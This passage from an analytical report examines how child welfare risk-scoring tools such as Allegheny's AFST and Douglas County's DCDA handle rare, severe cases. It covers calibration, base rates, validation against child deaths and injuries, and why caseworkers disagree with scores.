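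Los Angeles County's risk tool, which it began to pilot in August 2021, picks out the riskiest tenth of open investigations for closer supervision. Before the launch, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues had 42 referrals checked by hand against the source records (*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, 2022). They chose 31 of these because they involved something rare, such as a parent's loss of legal rights to a child or a positive drug test at birth.

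Unlike trimming, capping keeps the record but counts any value above a limit as the limit. Several variables in AFST Version 2 work this way. One records whether the mother had four or more previous live births, so four and nine are treated the same, and another groups all neighbourhoods with a poverty rate above 30%. Counts of earlier referrals and of months in jail have no cap in the variable list.

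Much more detail is lost before any researcher sees the data. *Predictive analytics in child protection* (Munro, 2019) repeats social work researcher Philip Gillingham's example of forms that ask whether a caregiver uses illegal drugs. A parent who occasionally smokes marijuana once the children are asleep gets the same tick as one who injects heroin several times a day. If the second family is an outlier, the form doesn't record what sets it apart, and no learning method can recover that detail from the tick.

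### Making rare outcomes count for more

When the outcome is uncommon, researchers can give it extra influence in training. Reweighting multiplies the loss for each child who had the outcome. Oversampling adds copies of those children's records, while undersampling discards some of the other records. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), a popular variant of oversampling, creates new cases by blending pairs of similar real ones. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues used reweighting in Los Angeles because only about 13% of investigated children went into placement.

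Giving rare cases extra weight worsens calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. If a calibrated model gives 100 children a 10% chance of placement, about ten will be placed. Suppose the researcher counts every placed child nine times when training the model. The ten placements then count as 90, equal to the 90 non-placements, and the model learns to predict 50% for a group whose true rate is 10%. The extra weight multiplies the predicted odds by roughly the same factor for every child, so the children's ranking, and therefore the AUC, hardly changes.

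In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of models on ten medical datasets, covering 605,842 patients, after using oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE to make the two outcomes equally common. AUC typically changed by a percentage point or less, mostly downwards, and calibration generally got worse. One task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had. Oversampling left one model's AUC at 83% but raised its mean squared error from 0.027 to 0.162, which is worse than the 0.038 that would result from predicting a 4% risk for every participant.

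Researchers disagree about how badly resampling damages calibration and how easily the damage can be repaired. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared methods on five public datasets and found that SMOTE did little damage, while undersampling did a great deal, which grew as the outcome became rarer. Liu also found that recalibration, a correction fitted to the finished model's predictions, removed the problem with almost no downside. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the technique, cites simulations in which recalibration didn't always work, and notes that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined had measured calibration. Recalibration seems worth trying, but the case for resampling is weak because, as Andersen and colleagues point out, lowering the threshold for action on a calibrated model can catch just as many of the rare cases.

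Inflated probabilities may do little harm in child welfare tools that show only a rank or a flag, because workers never see the probabilities. More fundamentally, reweighting placements doesn't help predict deaths, which these models don't target. Even if researchers did make death the target, duplicating Allegheny's 21 cases would add no information beyond what those 21 children provide.

### What a score of 20 conceals

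Ranking cases by estimated risk discards some of what a model has learned about extreme cases. Vaithianathan and colleagues used 221,519 records from greater Denver to set the DCDA's 20 bands, so about 11,000 records score 20. A child with an estimated 45% chance of placement and one with a 95% chance could both receive that score. In the middle of the scale, a similar difference in probability would separate two children by several bands.

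A model may assign an extreme family an extreme probability without the caseworker being able to tell. The worker sees a score of 20, which one child in 20 across the region receives, and may reasonably feel that the model did not account for how bad this case is. Allegheny's high-risk protocol loses more detail, because it gives every score from 18 to 20 the same label. In both counties the information is lost in the display, and the agencies could restore it by showing the probability or splitting the top band.

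### A good AUC with bad results on the rarest cases

The AUC is also an average. It is the percentage of unplaced children who scored lower than a child who went into placement, counting ties as half, averaged over all the children who went into placement. Hall and colleagues call an AUC of 90% or more excellent, 80% to 90% good, 70% to 80% fair and anything lower poor.

Because it is an average over placed children, the AUC says little about a small group of them. Suppose 1,000 children went into placement, five of them after near-fatal injuries. For the other 995, the average percentage is 80. For the five, the model fails badly and the average is 20, far worse than chance. The AUC is then

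0.995 × 80% + 0.005 × 20% = 79.7%.

Getting the five worst cases almost completely wrong lowered the model's AUC by 0.3 of a percentage point, well within the margin of error for a test set of that size. The researchers in both Allegheny and Los Angeles tuned their lasso models to maximise AUC, so the tuning did little to favour a version that ranked such children better.

A child who dies at home without going into placement is in the unplaced group, so a high score for that child slightly lowers the AUC.

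AUC also does not account for how common the outcome is. Andersen and colleagues warn that a model can have a high AUC even when most of the people it flags will never have the outcome.

### One flag in three, or one in 445

Munro, an emeritus professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a hypothetical test that correctly flags 90% of abusive families (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of other families (its specificity). She supposes that 10% of all families are abusive (the base rate).

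If ten out of 100 families are abusive, and the test flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 18 of the other 90 (20%), then nine of its 27 flags are correct, or one in three. If 40 of the 100 families were abusive, the same test would flag 48 families and be right about 36 of them, or three in four. The share of correct flags rises only because abuse is more common in the second group.

If an outcome affects one child in 2,000, ten children in a group of 20,000 will suffer it, and the test will flag nine of them. It will also flag 20% of the other 19,990, which is 3,998 children. Only nine of the 4,007 flags will be correct, or about one in 445.

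| Base rate | Children or families | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 9 | 3,998 | 0.2% |

Partners for Our Children, a child welfare policy group in Washington State, similarly concludes that probably more than 99% of flags would be false if a tool tried to predict deaths. For one in three flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the test would need a specificity of 99.9%, far higher than any risk tool for families achieves.

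People often overlook the base rate. Munro describes an experiment in which staff and students at Harvard Medical School estimated how likely a patient who tested positive was to have the disease. Many gave the test's sensitivity instead. A caseworker who makes the same mistake will trust a high score too much, though one who has seen many false alarms may trust it too little.

The test still has some value despite the 0.2% figure. The fifth of children it flags suffer nine-tenths of the harm, which makes them four and a half times as likely as the average child to suffer the outcome. A flag could justify a phone call or a second look at the file, but never removing a child from home.

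A caseworker with the same sensitivity and specificity as the software would be wrong just as often on the same cases. To do better, the caseworker would need a rare, decisive fact that isn't in the records.

### Method, rarity or target

These failures have different causes, and a useful test of each is to ask what would put it right.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme family distorts the weights | Method | A penalty, or a cap on extreme values |
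| A penalty removes a rare but telling fact | Method | Standardising, or a lower penalty for that fact |
| Oversampling inflates the probabilities | Method | Fitting to the original data, or recalibration |
| Very different risks share a score of 20 | Display | A finer scale at the top |
| A weight rests on five families | Rarity | More years of data, or records pooled across counties |
| Nearly all flags for a coming death are false | Rarity | New information about the families, if there is any |
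| A death at home counts as a successful low prediction | Target | A target that includes severe harm |

Researchers know how to avoid most of the failures of method, and the similar results of Allegheny's three main models suggest that a more sophisticated algorithm would improve predictions little. The rarity of extreme cases is harder to overcome. Pooling records across a region helps a bit, which is one reason it was useful for Douglas County to have records from all of greater Denver, but even a large region has few deaths to learn from. Rarity also makes these cases harder for caseworkers to judge, so it can't by itself explain why their judgements differ from the score.

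The choice of target can explain some disagreement, because a caseworker worried about severe harm and a model that predicts placement may disagree even when both are right. How much this matters for the most severe cases depends on whether the families in which children die or suffer serious injuries are also the families from which courts remove children. If they largely are, a model that predicts placement will give those children high scores even if its training data included no deaths.

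## How well risk scores pick out the severest harm

Researchers have checked placement scores and similar predictions against severe harm by linking child welfare records with death certificates, hospital records and agency files on the worst incidents. Severe harm was several times as common among children with high scores, and the most direct test, from Denver, found no sign that models were worse at predicting deaths than lesser harm. However, nearly all high-scoring children escape severe harm, and many of the children who suffer it had middling scores.

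Four studies provide most of the evidence. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (2018), scored a whole year of births in New Zealand. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who later helped to build the AFST, followed eight years of births in California in *Do "Accidents" Happen?* (published as Hornstein, 2010). A third study, whose results Auckland University of Technology (AUT) announced in *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), compared AFST scores with visits to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In the fourth, Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the DCDA against the most serious incidents in greater Denver. Vaithianathan or Putnam-Hornstein worked on each study, so none is independent of the people who build these tools.

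| Place | Children | What the score predicts | Harm checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 60,006 born in 2011, followed to age three | An official finding of maltreatment by age two | Death and hospital treatment for injury | Half of injury deaths were in the top tenth of risk |
| California | 4.3 million born from 1999 to 2006, followed to age five | No score, only an earlier report to child protection | Death from injury | Reported children died of intentional injuries at five times the rate of similar unreported children |
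| Allegheny County | 47,305 with a referral between April 2010 and May 2016 | Placement within two years | Hospital visits for injury | 2.0 abuse injuries per 100 children in the top 5%, 0.2 in the bottom half |
| Greater Denver | Children with a referral between January 2015 and September 2016, followed to July 2017 | Placement within two years | Severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents | 31% of deaths and near-deaths had an earlier score of 19 or 20 |

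### Half the deaths in a tenth of the children

The New Zealand researchers fitted their model to children born in 2010 and scored those born in 2011, using government records such as the mother's age and the parents' contact with the criminal justice system. The most quoted result, from a press release by the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), is that half of the children who died of injuries, accidental or inflicted, had been in the top tenth of risk on the day they were born. The same was true of half of the children admitted to hospital with injuries related to maltreatment.

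If the score had nothing to do with injury, the top tenth would contain a tenth of the deaths. Half is five times as many. The contrast with the remaining nine-tenths is greater still:

(0.5 / 0.1) ÷ (0.5 / 0.9) = 9.

Deaths from all causes after the first month of life were less concentrated among high-scoring children. The rate in the top tenth was 4.8 times the rate among other children, so that group accounted for about 35% of those deaths. Illness presumably explains much of the lower concentration, since a model of maltreatment is unlikely to predict a heart defect. When Vaithianathan and colleagues widened the New Zealand group to the top fifth, the ratio was 4.2, and the group accounted for about 51% of deaths. Doubling the number of families therefore raised the share of deaths covered by 16 percentage points.

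Risk scores still cannot identify which child will die. *Child Maltreatment 2023* (Children's Bureau, 2025) gives the American death rate from maltreatment for babies under one as 24.11 per 100,000. At that rate, about 14 of 60,006 babies would die in their first year. If half of them had scores in the top tenth, there would be about seven deaths among those 6,001 babies, or one in about 830. The other seven or so would be among the 54,005 babies with lower scores.

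Whether one in 830 is useful depends on what an agency does with it. The New Zealand researchers suggest that medical staff could offer intensive voluntary support to high-scoring families. This would reach half of the babies at risk of dying and do little harm to the other families. But a caseworker who treated all 6,001 families as likely to kill a child would be wrong about 5,994 of them.

### An earlier report as a warning

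Hornstein tested a simpler predictor than a risk score, which was whether a child had already been reported for maltreatment. She linked California's birth, child protection and death records, which covered more than 500,000 children with a maltreatment report and about 2,000 who died of injuries before they were five. An earlier report, whatever its outcome, was the strongest predictor that a child would die of an injury. Reported children died from accidents at twice the rate of unreported children of similar background, and from intentional injuries at five times the rate.

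Children with an earlier allegation of physical abuse died from intentional injuries at 38 times the rate of children with no report. Their risk of death from injury was also notably higher than that of children with reports of neglect or sexual abuse. This supports screeners who pay attention to allegations of violence. It seems to conflict with Gelles's remark that strings of neglect reports, not escalating violence, come before a killing. But both can be true, because neglect reports are so much more common that they can precede most deaths even if each one signals less danger.

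Even with a ratio of 38, such a death is very unlikely. Across all the Californian children, about 47 in 100,000 died of any injury within five years. Multiplying that rate by 38 gives 1.8%, which is an overestimate because the rate includes accidents. So fewer than 2 in 100 children with an allegation of physical abuse would die such a death.

Children whose reports the agency had screened out also died of injuries at significantly higher rates than similar children whom nobody had reported. Hornstein takes this as evidence that screened-out children are in more danger than other children of the same background. It doesn't establish that screeners turned away the wrong referrals, because the comparison leaves out children whom the agency investigated.

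### Hospital injuries in Pittsburgh

The Allegheny study tested whether a score that predicts placement also identifies children who suffer physical harm. Among children in the top 5% of scores, 14.5 in 100 had a hospital visit for an injury of any kind, compared with 4.9 in 100 in the bottom half. The relative gap was wider for the most severe categories. The rates for the two groups were 2.0 and 0.2 in 100 for abuse injuries, and 1.0 and 0.1 in 100 for suicide attempts or other self-harm.

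High-scoring families might just use hospitals more. To check, the researchers also looked at visits for cancer, which parenting should hardly affect, and found no link with the score. This test is sensible but limited, because families take a child with cancer to hospital whatever their habits, but differ in whether they take a child with a sprained wrist to the emergency department or wait to see if it gets better. The results for abuse are less open to this objection, though a doctor who knows that a family has a long child welfare history may be quicker to diagnose abuse.

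The study settles part of the debate about whether removal can stand in for future harm, though AUT says it settles all of it. A score that only measured the agency's habits would hardly separate children so well by their injuries. But the bottom half contains ten times as many children as the top 5%, so with 47,305 children in the study, each group has roughly 47 with an abuse injury. A screener who relaxed about every referral in the bottom half would therefore overlook about as many abuse injuries as the top 5% contains.

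### Whether the worst cases score badly

The Denver study is the most relevant to the outlier explanation because it reports deaths and near-deaths separately from a wider group of severe incidents. Vaithianathan and colleagues looked for incidents more than 60 days after a scored referral, so that the score and the incident would not belong to the same episode. They found 432 children with such an incident.

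Few of these children had the low scores that the outlier explanation predicts. Only 5.8% of the cases had scored in the lowest quarter of risk, and more than half had scored in the highest. Among deaths and near-deaths, 3.7% had scored in the lowest quarter and just over 55% in the highest. In the whole group, 27% had scored 19 or 20, compared with 31% of deaths and near-deaths. The tool therefore did slightly better on the worst cases. The results are closer to Berger's pile of needles, although 45% of the deaths and near-deaths fell outside the top quarter.

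Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, tested several models on 14,417 Allegheny records. Two errors affected the AFST's first reported accuracy. Siblings had been split between the fitting and test data, and the researchers had chosen the model's 71 variables after looking at all the data, including the test records. They therefore built a copy without either error. Its AUC for placement, the outcome the AFST is built to predict, was 74%. The top quarter of its scores contained 54% of the children who went into placement and 20% of those who did not.

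Since 13% of investigated children entered placement, about 29% of the children in that top quarter did. The best model in the comparison, XGBoost, reached an AUC of 80% and caught 61% of placements. The comparison with the 55% is loose, because these figures are for placement in Allegheny and the 55% is for deaths and near-deaths in Denver. But if a placement model did poorly on the severest cases, it should catch a much smaller share of them than of placements, and there is no such drop.

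The Denver figures do flatter the tool. Where a child had several earlier referrals, the researchers used the highest score. The 432 children had 957 scored referrals between them, or 2.2 each. A child with two referrals and purely random scores would reach the top tenth at least once with probability

1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

A child's scores tend to be similar to each other, so the 31% should be compared with a figure between 10% and about 20%. The check also covered all the scored records, including the 70% that the researchers had used to fit the model. A child who nearly died probably went into placement, in which case the researchers had already used that placement to fit the model.

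The relationship also differs by ethnicity. Children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the others to have a later death or near-death on file, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.6 to 5.8. For Hispanic children the ratio was 5.6, with an interval of 3.2 to 10.0. For children recorded as non-Hispanic it was 1.5, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.8, which includes 1, the value that would mean no relationship. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that the intervals overlap across all racial groups, but these two do not. The strong overall result comes in large part from Hispanic children, and the evidence for the other children is weak.

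All of these tests concern children's histories. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the AFST, which did not then include the allegation, "may just as easily miss acute incidents" that call for immediate investigation. A child with a fresh skull fracture but nothing worrying in their records would get a low score, and the caseworker would be right to ignore the score.

### Tools that tried to name the child

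Los Angeles County's child welfare department and the software company SAS built Project AURA to predict the worst outcomes directly. It scored the likelihood of a tragic outcome for children already in contact with the department. The pilot ended in October 2014. Nash (2017), the retired judge who headed the county's Office of Child Protection, reports in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* that the tool correctly picked out 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829, so about one flag in 23 was right. The county dropped the project, chiefly because so many false alarms would have overwhelmed its staff, but also because SAS would not reveal how the score worked.

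One correct flag in 23 is far better than one in 830, although the harms and the children differ. Los Angeles considered its result a failure and the New Zealand researchers considered theirs a success, largely because they wanted different things from a score. One in 23 might be useful for deciding which files a supervisor should read twice. Nash gives no figure for the children AURA missed, so we can't tell what a second reading would have achieved.

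Illinois had a similar experience with Rapid Safety Feedback, a commercial tool that it abandoned in December 2017. The Chicago Tribune reported that the software had given more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or serious injury, but had given little or no warning about several children whose deaths made the news. False alarms and missed deaths should be expected when the outcome is this rare. The stated probabilities were a separate fault, because a score can rank children usefully without putting the risk for those at the top at 90%. Caseworkers who repeatedly saw those predictions fail had good reason to stop believing the tool.

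Nash also examined the older checklist, SDM, after 11-year-old Yonatan A. died in August 2016. The department had investigated his family four times during his life. Each time, the SDM risk assessment rated the family as high risk for another referral, but a separate SDM form indicated no immediate danger.

The county's wider figures are harder to interpret. Of the children who died, 142 (56%) had a high or very high SDM rating and 112 had a low or moderate one. To judge whether this shows that the ratings are a useful warning, as Nash thinks, we would need to know what share of all the families the county investigated had a high or very high rating. If that share were also 56%, deaths would be just as common among families with lower ratings.

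The same problem affects another of Nash's comparisons. The department had substantiated the earlier allegation, meaning that it had officially found maltreatment, in 99 of the deaths, and had not done so in 167. Nash treats this as a reason to rely less on substantiation. But most investigations end without substantiation, so children with a substantiated allegation could still be in much greater danger on average, as Hornstein's results for California suggest they are.

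### High accuracy, few of the children found

Some models fail on outcomes that are not especially rare. In 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre in England, published results from models it had built to predict eight outcomes in four local authorities. The outcomes concerned how a child's case would develop, such as whether it would escalate, rather than death or injury. None of the models met the standard the researchers had set in advance. On average, they missed four out of five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Extreme cases can't explain these failures, which suggests that a caseworker may have reason to distrust a score on ordinary cases.

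In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained 14 models to predict whether children would go home to their parents, using records from a family reunification agency in the American Midwest. Some models used scores from two standard questionnaires, one about parents' attitudes and one about how the family functions. Others used topics that software had extracted from caseworkers' notes. The most accurate model was right 86.4% of the time, yet it identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go home. The best model based on the notes identified 35.7% of them.

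A model can be highly accurate and still identify few of the children who did not return home, because most children did. If 86 in 100 children return, someone who predicts a return for every child will be right 86% of the time but will identify none of the 14 who don't. Moon and colleagues conclude that agencies should move away from prediction. Their results are strong evidence against judging a model by its accuracy, but weaker evidence against tools like the AFST, which use linked records rather than questionnaires. The most accurate model had data on only 145 families, so the 16.7% must depend on a handful of children.

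A newer study seems to have the same weakness, though it reports the reverse. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) describes a model that looks for abuse and neglect in the insurance claims of 50,515 children in New York State, 26.6% of whom had a diagnosis of maltreatment. The paper gives a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 9.5% and an accuracy of 74.8%. These don't fit together. With that mix of children, the accuracy would be

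0.266 × 98.5% + 0.734 × 9.5% = 33.2%.

Swapping the two rates gives 0.734 × 98.5% + 0.266 × 9.5% = 74.8%, which matches the published figure, so the most likely explanation is that the paper reversed them. If so, the model correctly classified nearly all the children without a diagnosis but identified fewer than one in ten of those with one. Its AUC was 62%, which is poor whether or not the rates were reversed.

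### Deaths that never reach a hotline

A hotline tool can score only children who have been reported. The New York City Administration for Children's Services' *Annual Child Fatality Report* reviews 47 deaths from 2024 in families the agency already knew. It leaves out another 48 in families with no child welfare history in the previous ten years. All 95 deaths were reported as possible maltreatment, but maltreatment did not necessarily cause every one. The share of known families was higher in Los Angeles, where 895 of the 1,211 children in Nash's analysis had earlier contact with the department.

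Screening scores can't flag children who were never referred, which limits how much of the severest harm they can pick out. In Denver, 31% of the children who died or nearly died after an earlier referral had scored 19 or 20. If half of all children who died or nearly died had no earlier referral, as in New York, the share would fall to about 15%. Caseworkers can't help those children either, so these cases don't contribute to the disagreement over scores, although they make up a large part of the harm that the public holds agencies responsible for.

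### How many children die

The latest volume of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, published in January 2026, reports 1,773 deaths from abuse and neglect in the year to September 2024, or 2.41 per 100,000 children, compared with 1,979 the year before. Marie Cohen, in a blog post also called *Child Maltreatment 2024*, argues that the fall is not real. The national count fell by 206, and the counts in five states fell by a combined 210.

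The states' explanations have little to do with children's safety. Texas, where the count fell from 187 to 107, had narrowed its legal definition of neglect and added a further review of some findings. Maryland stopped reporting every death it investigated, which it had done by mistake for years. North Carolina blamed an unstable database. Cohen adds that the totals are too low in any year because many states don't consult all the available sources. Cohen also notes that a death enters the count when officials decide its cause, sometimes years after the child died.

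These problems also weaken the evidence, cited by campaigners such as NCCPR, that removing fewer children does not lead to more deaths. Cohen discusses one such study, by Edwards, Fong and Apel. Sarah Font and Putnam-Hornstein object that, because deaths are counted late, the study partly tests whether this year's placements predict deaths that have already happened.

An undercount matters most for checking risk scores if it is uneven. Suppose two babies die in unsafe sleeping positions, one in a family with six earlier referrals and the other in a family with none. If officials call the first death neglect and the second an accident, the score will seem to have predicted maltreatment when it has only predicted how officials would label a death. The New Zealand and Californian studies largely avoid this problem because they count injury deaths of every kind, whereas the Denver study depends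 on what the agency recorded.

### When the agency steps in

Moon and colleagues point out that agencies are likely to intervene with the families they consider high risk, which confuses any comparison between scores and later injuries. Better counting would not solve this problem. The Allegheny and Denver data come from before each county introduced its tool, so the scores themselves influenced nobody, but caseworkers could see much of the history the scores are based on.

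When agencies prevent injuries among high-scoring children, the scores can look less predictive than they are. If nobody intervened, a severe injury might befall 40 in 1,000 children with a score of 20 and 4 in 1,000 with a score of 5, a ratio of ten. If agencies prevent half of the injuries in the first group and none in the second, the records will show 20 and 4 per 1,000, and the ratio will appear to be five. Hornstein found that placement in foster care, even for a single day, was associated with a lower risk of death, which gives some reason to think that this happens. The ratio could also be biased upward, because an investigator who visits a home may notice injuries that would go unrecorded in a family nobody visits. This second bias affects deaths less than bruises.

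Placement is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it depends on what agencies and courts do as well as on what happens to children. Chouldechova and colleagues note that differences in how the system treats racial groups could make placement reflect real harm more closely for some children than for others. In their test of the AFST copy, about 50% of Black children with a score of 20 were placed, compared with about 30% of white children. For injuries, the pattern seems to be reversed. AUT reports that the AFST was particularly sensitive to the risks facing white children, and in Denver a high score was associated with only 1.4 times the risk of death or near-death for Black children.

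One explanation is that agencies remove Black children at a lower level of danger, so a high score for a Black child reflects the agency's behaviour more and the danger less. The Denver ratio could also be due to chance, because only 53 of the 432 children were Black and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.9. Still, a caseworker who thinks a high score exaggerates the danger to a Black child has some evidence for that view, and that evidence does not involve outliers.

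## What caseworkers say when they disagree with a score

Validation studies can show when a caseworker would be right to distrust a score, but not why caseworkers go against one. Most of the complaints that researchers have recorded are about high scores for families the caseworker considers fairly safe. The caseworker usually objects because of something they know that the model leaves out. If outliers were the reason for the disagreement, as Saxena and colleagues suggest, caseworkers should complain mainly about low scores for children in grave danger.

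### Forty-one recorded meetings

The most direct evidence comes from Douglas County, where Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied what RED Teams said while they were deciding. Soon after introducing the DCDA, the county began filming meetings as part of a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score. It filmed 52 meetings but saved only 41 recordings properly. Research assistants transcribed those, which covered 207 referrals, and the researchers grouped the caseworkers' remarks by theme.

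Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, including three on the family's history and four and a half on the new report. Teams with access to the DCDA opened it after their first discussion. The screen showed the child's score and the placement rate for each score on the scale, but caseworkers discussed only the child's score. The placement rate at the time was 35% for a score of 20 and under 5% for scores below 9.

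The caseworkers knew researchers would study the recordings, and one told another, "this is why they're watching us." Eiermann and colleagues think self-censorship is unlikely, because staff chatted freely about their personal lives and didn't know the research questions. But a caseworker who thought the tool was pointless might still have used it more dutifully while being recorded. The recordings also come from a single wealthy county. Referrals there that need an immediate response skip the RED Team, so the transcripts probably contain few of the most serious cases.

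### When the score appeared

When a score matched the team's decision, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. "If your decision is supported," one said, "you're good." The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team, even though a low score for a referral the team wants to screen out leaves out the current allegation just as a high score does. Some of the caseworkers' reasons for disputing scores may therefore be justifications for decisions they had already made.

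Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers. One team that couldn't decide about a complicated referral opened the DCDA and found a score of 8, which didn't help. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number," and another described mid-range scores as "useless." Teams have to decide whether to investigate, and a mid-range score doesn't favour either choice. They could have chosen a placement rate above which they would investigate, but none did.

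High scores changed only two decisions. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching. In the second, a team planned to screen out allegations of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable." The team then alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation. Both allegations were serious, and in both cases the score made the team more cautious. If outlier cases explained the disagreement, one would expect caseworkers to raise the alarm about such children without being prompted by the score.

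### Decisions that hardly followed the scores

Eiermann and colleagues also ran a logistic regression of the teams' decisions on the scores. The coefficient was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72, so they found no significant association. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of screening in by

e^−0.02 = 0.98.

They take this as confirmation that scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider. The sample is too small for the figure to establish that. The figure's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so from a score of 1 to a score of 20, the odds of screening in could fall to about a seventh of their starting level or rise to about three times that level.

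The county's older records suggest that the true association between scores and screening decisions is weak but positive. Before the DCDA existed, Douglas County's teams screened in 46% of the children who would have scored 1 and fewer than 60% of those who would have scored 20. These rates imply a coefficient of no more than 0.03, which is well inside the interval.

The regression is more useful as a test of where the disagreement lies. Suppose that teams and scores agreed about ordinary referrals and differed only over a few extreme ones. Teams might then screen in 20% of referrals with a score of 1 and 80% of those with a score of 20, which would give a coefficient of

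(ln 4 − ln 0.25) / 19 = 0.15.

This is far above the interval's upper bound. A few unusual cases couldn't reduce it to zero, so the disagreement in Douglas County must also occur in ordinary referrals.

### History, single factors and context

Eiermann and colleagues sort the caseworkers' explanations into three groups: the score gives too much weight to history, gives too much weight to particular risk factors, or lacks information about the family's circumstances. The table lists six of the referrals they describe.

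| Referral | Score | The caseworkers' explanation | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child injured in an altercation with their mother | One caseworker guessed it would be 1 without the family's history | The injury doesn't count | Would be too low |
| A divorce that may have led to a parent's drinking and drug use | "Probably low" | Recent events don't count | Too low |
| Old reports and concerns about a parent's substance use | 19 | The agency had already investigated them | Too high |
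| Parents who drank but had been sober for two weeks | Higher than the team thought right | Alcohol counts too much | Too high |
| Earlier allegations against a parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight | Higher than the team thought right | The wrong adult counts | Too high |
| Suspected neglect of a child who had food and soap and got home from school | 19 | Details of the parenting don't count | Too high |

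The researchers chose these examples to illustrate themes, so they don't show how common each complaint was. But four of the six concern scores that seemed too high, and the caseworkers didn't describe an extreme case in any of those four.

The case of the injured child comes closest to fitting the outlier explanation. The caseworker said the team would investigate whatever the score, because the mother had hurt the child, and guessed that without the family's record the score "would be a 1." But that low score was hypothetical, and the caseworker was partly mistaken about the tool, since the record came from the criminal courts, whose data the DCDA didn't use. The caseworker was right that the DCDA left out the injury, but it left out every injury in a new report. This omission matters more when the injury is severe, but it would remain even if the model handled outliers perfectly.

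The other case concerns families in which a child has already died. "With a fatality I don't know how [the score] can't be high," one caseworker said. Another thought that a low score after a death would mean the tool had a problem. Here the caseworkers do have an outlier in mind, and their worry is reasonable, because a penalised model can give too little weight to a rare fact such as a child's death. But both were talking about what the score should be, not complaining that a particular score had been too low.

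Whether a past death should always produce a high score depends on what the model predicts. A death from illness may have little bearing on whether a court removes a surviving sibling. Even after a death from abuse, the risk of placement may have fallen if the person responsible is in prison. A caseworker may still want to visit the family because a mistake could do so much harm. That is a reason to investigate at a lower level of risk, but it doesn't show that the model has estimated the risk badly.

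When caseworkers complained about single factors, they mostly cited ordinary problems. They thought the scores were especially sensitive to parents' drinking, allegations of sexual abuse and abuse of young children, though they lacked the technical knowledge to check. They discounted drinking unless it endangered the child. One explained that regular drinking wasn't enough for an investigation, but that a child's report of a parent driving her while drunk was different. Drinking is too common to make a family an outlier, and a record of alcohol problems doesn't show whether the drinking endangers the child.

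The third group, missing context, is the broadest. Caseworkers trusted reports from police officers and health workers more than those from young children or divorcing parents. They knew which local services could help and who was looking after the child that week. They justified four decisions to screen out by saying that social workers were already in touch with the family or that someone had referred the parent to a substance abuse counsellor. Those four may not be disagreements about risk, because a caseworker can accept that a child is likely to enter placement and still think that a second investigation would add nothing to the first.

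### The father in jail and the visiting relative

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found the same gaps in Allegheny, where the tool had been in use for about five years. The researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched seven screening recommendations and 14 decisions by supervisors, enough to see how people reason but too few to measure how often they disagree with the score.

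One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller's account of a relative who was visiting the child alarmed the staff, and they screened the referral in. The model had no information about the visit. Both cases are close to Meehl's broken leg, since a caseworker can check the fact and it plainly changes the risk. The father's absence lowers the risk and the relative's visit raises it, so a model without such facts would overestimate the risk in some mild cases and underestimate it in some severe ones.

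Staff also discounted high scores that they attributed to "retaliation reports," in which separated parents keep reporting each other. A supervisor gave truancy as an obvious example of a wrong score, because missing school doesn't put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff decided whether to override a score mainly by considering who made the allegation and its details, most of which the AFST's broad categories leave out.

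Some staff objected to what the score predicts, and even perfect accuracy would not have resolved their objection. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, not two years ahead. One screener pointed out that an investigation itself makes placement more likely, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children." Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how to combine it with their judgement of immediate danger.

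Caseworkers' accounts of how they use scores aren't always reliable. One screener told researchers that the AFST had never changed any of their recommendations. But while the researchers were watching, the same screener switched from screening a case out to screening it in after seeing a high score, although the score wasn't high enough to trigger the county's high-risk rule. Interviews may therefore understate the influence of scores.

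### A form whose result could only go up

Caseworkers made similar complaints about the older points-based tools, which suggests that machine learning isn't the cause. Bosk (2015), in *All Unhappy Families*, interviewed 35 caseworkers in a state she calls State A, where the law required the SDM risk assessment. Once an investigator had found maltreatment, the total on the form largely determined what happened next. A parent with a high total was put on a state register of people responsible for abuse or neglect and could lose a job as a result. The highest category meant asking a court to remove the child.

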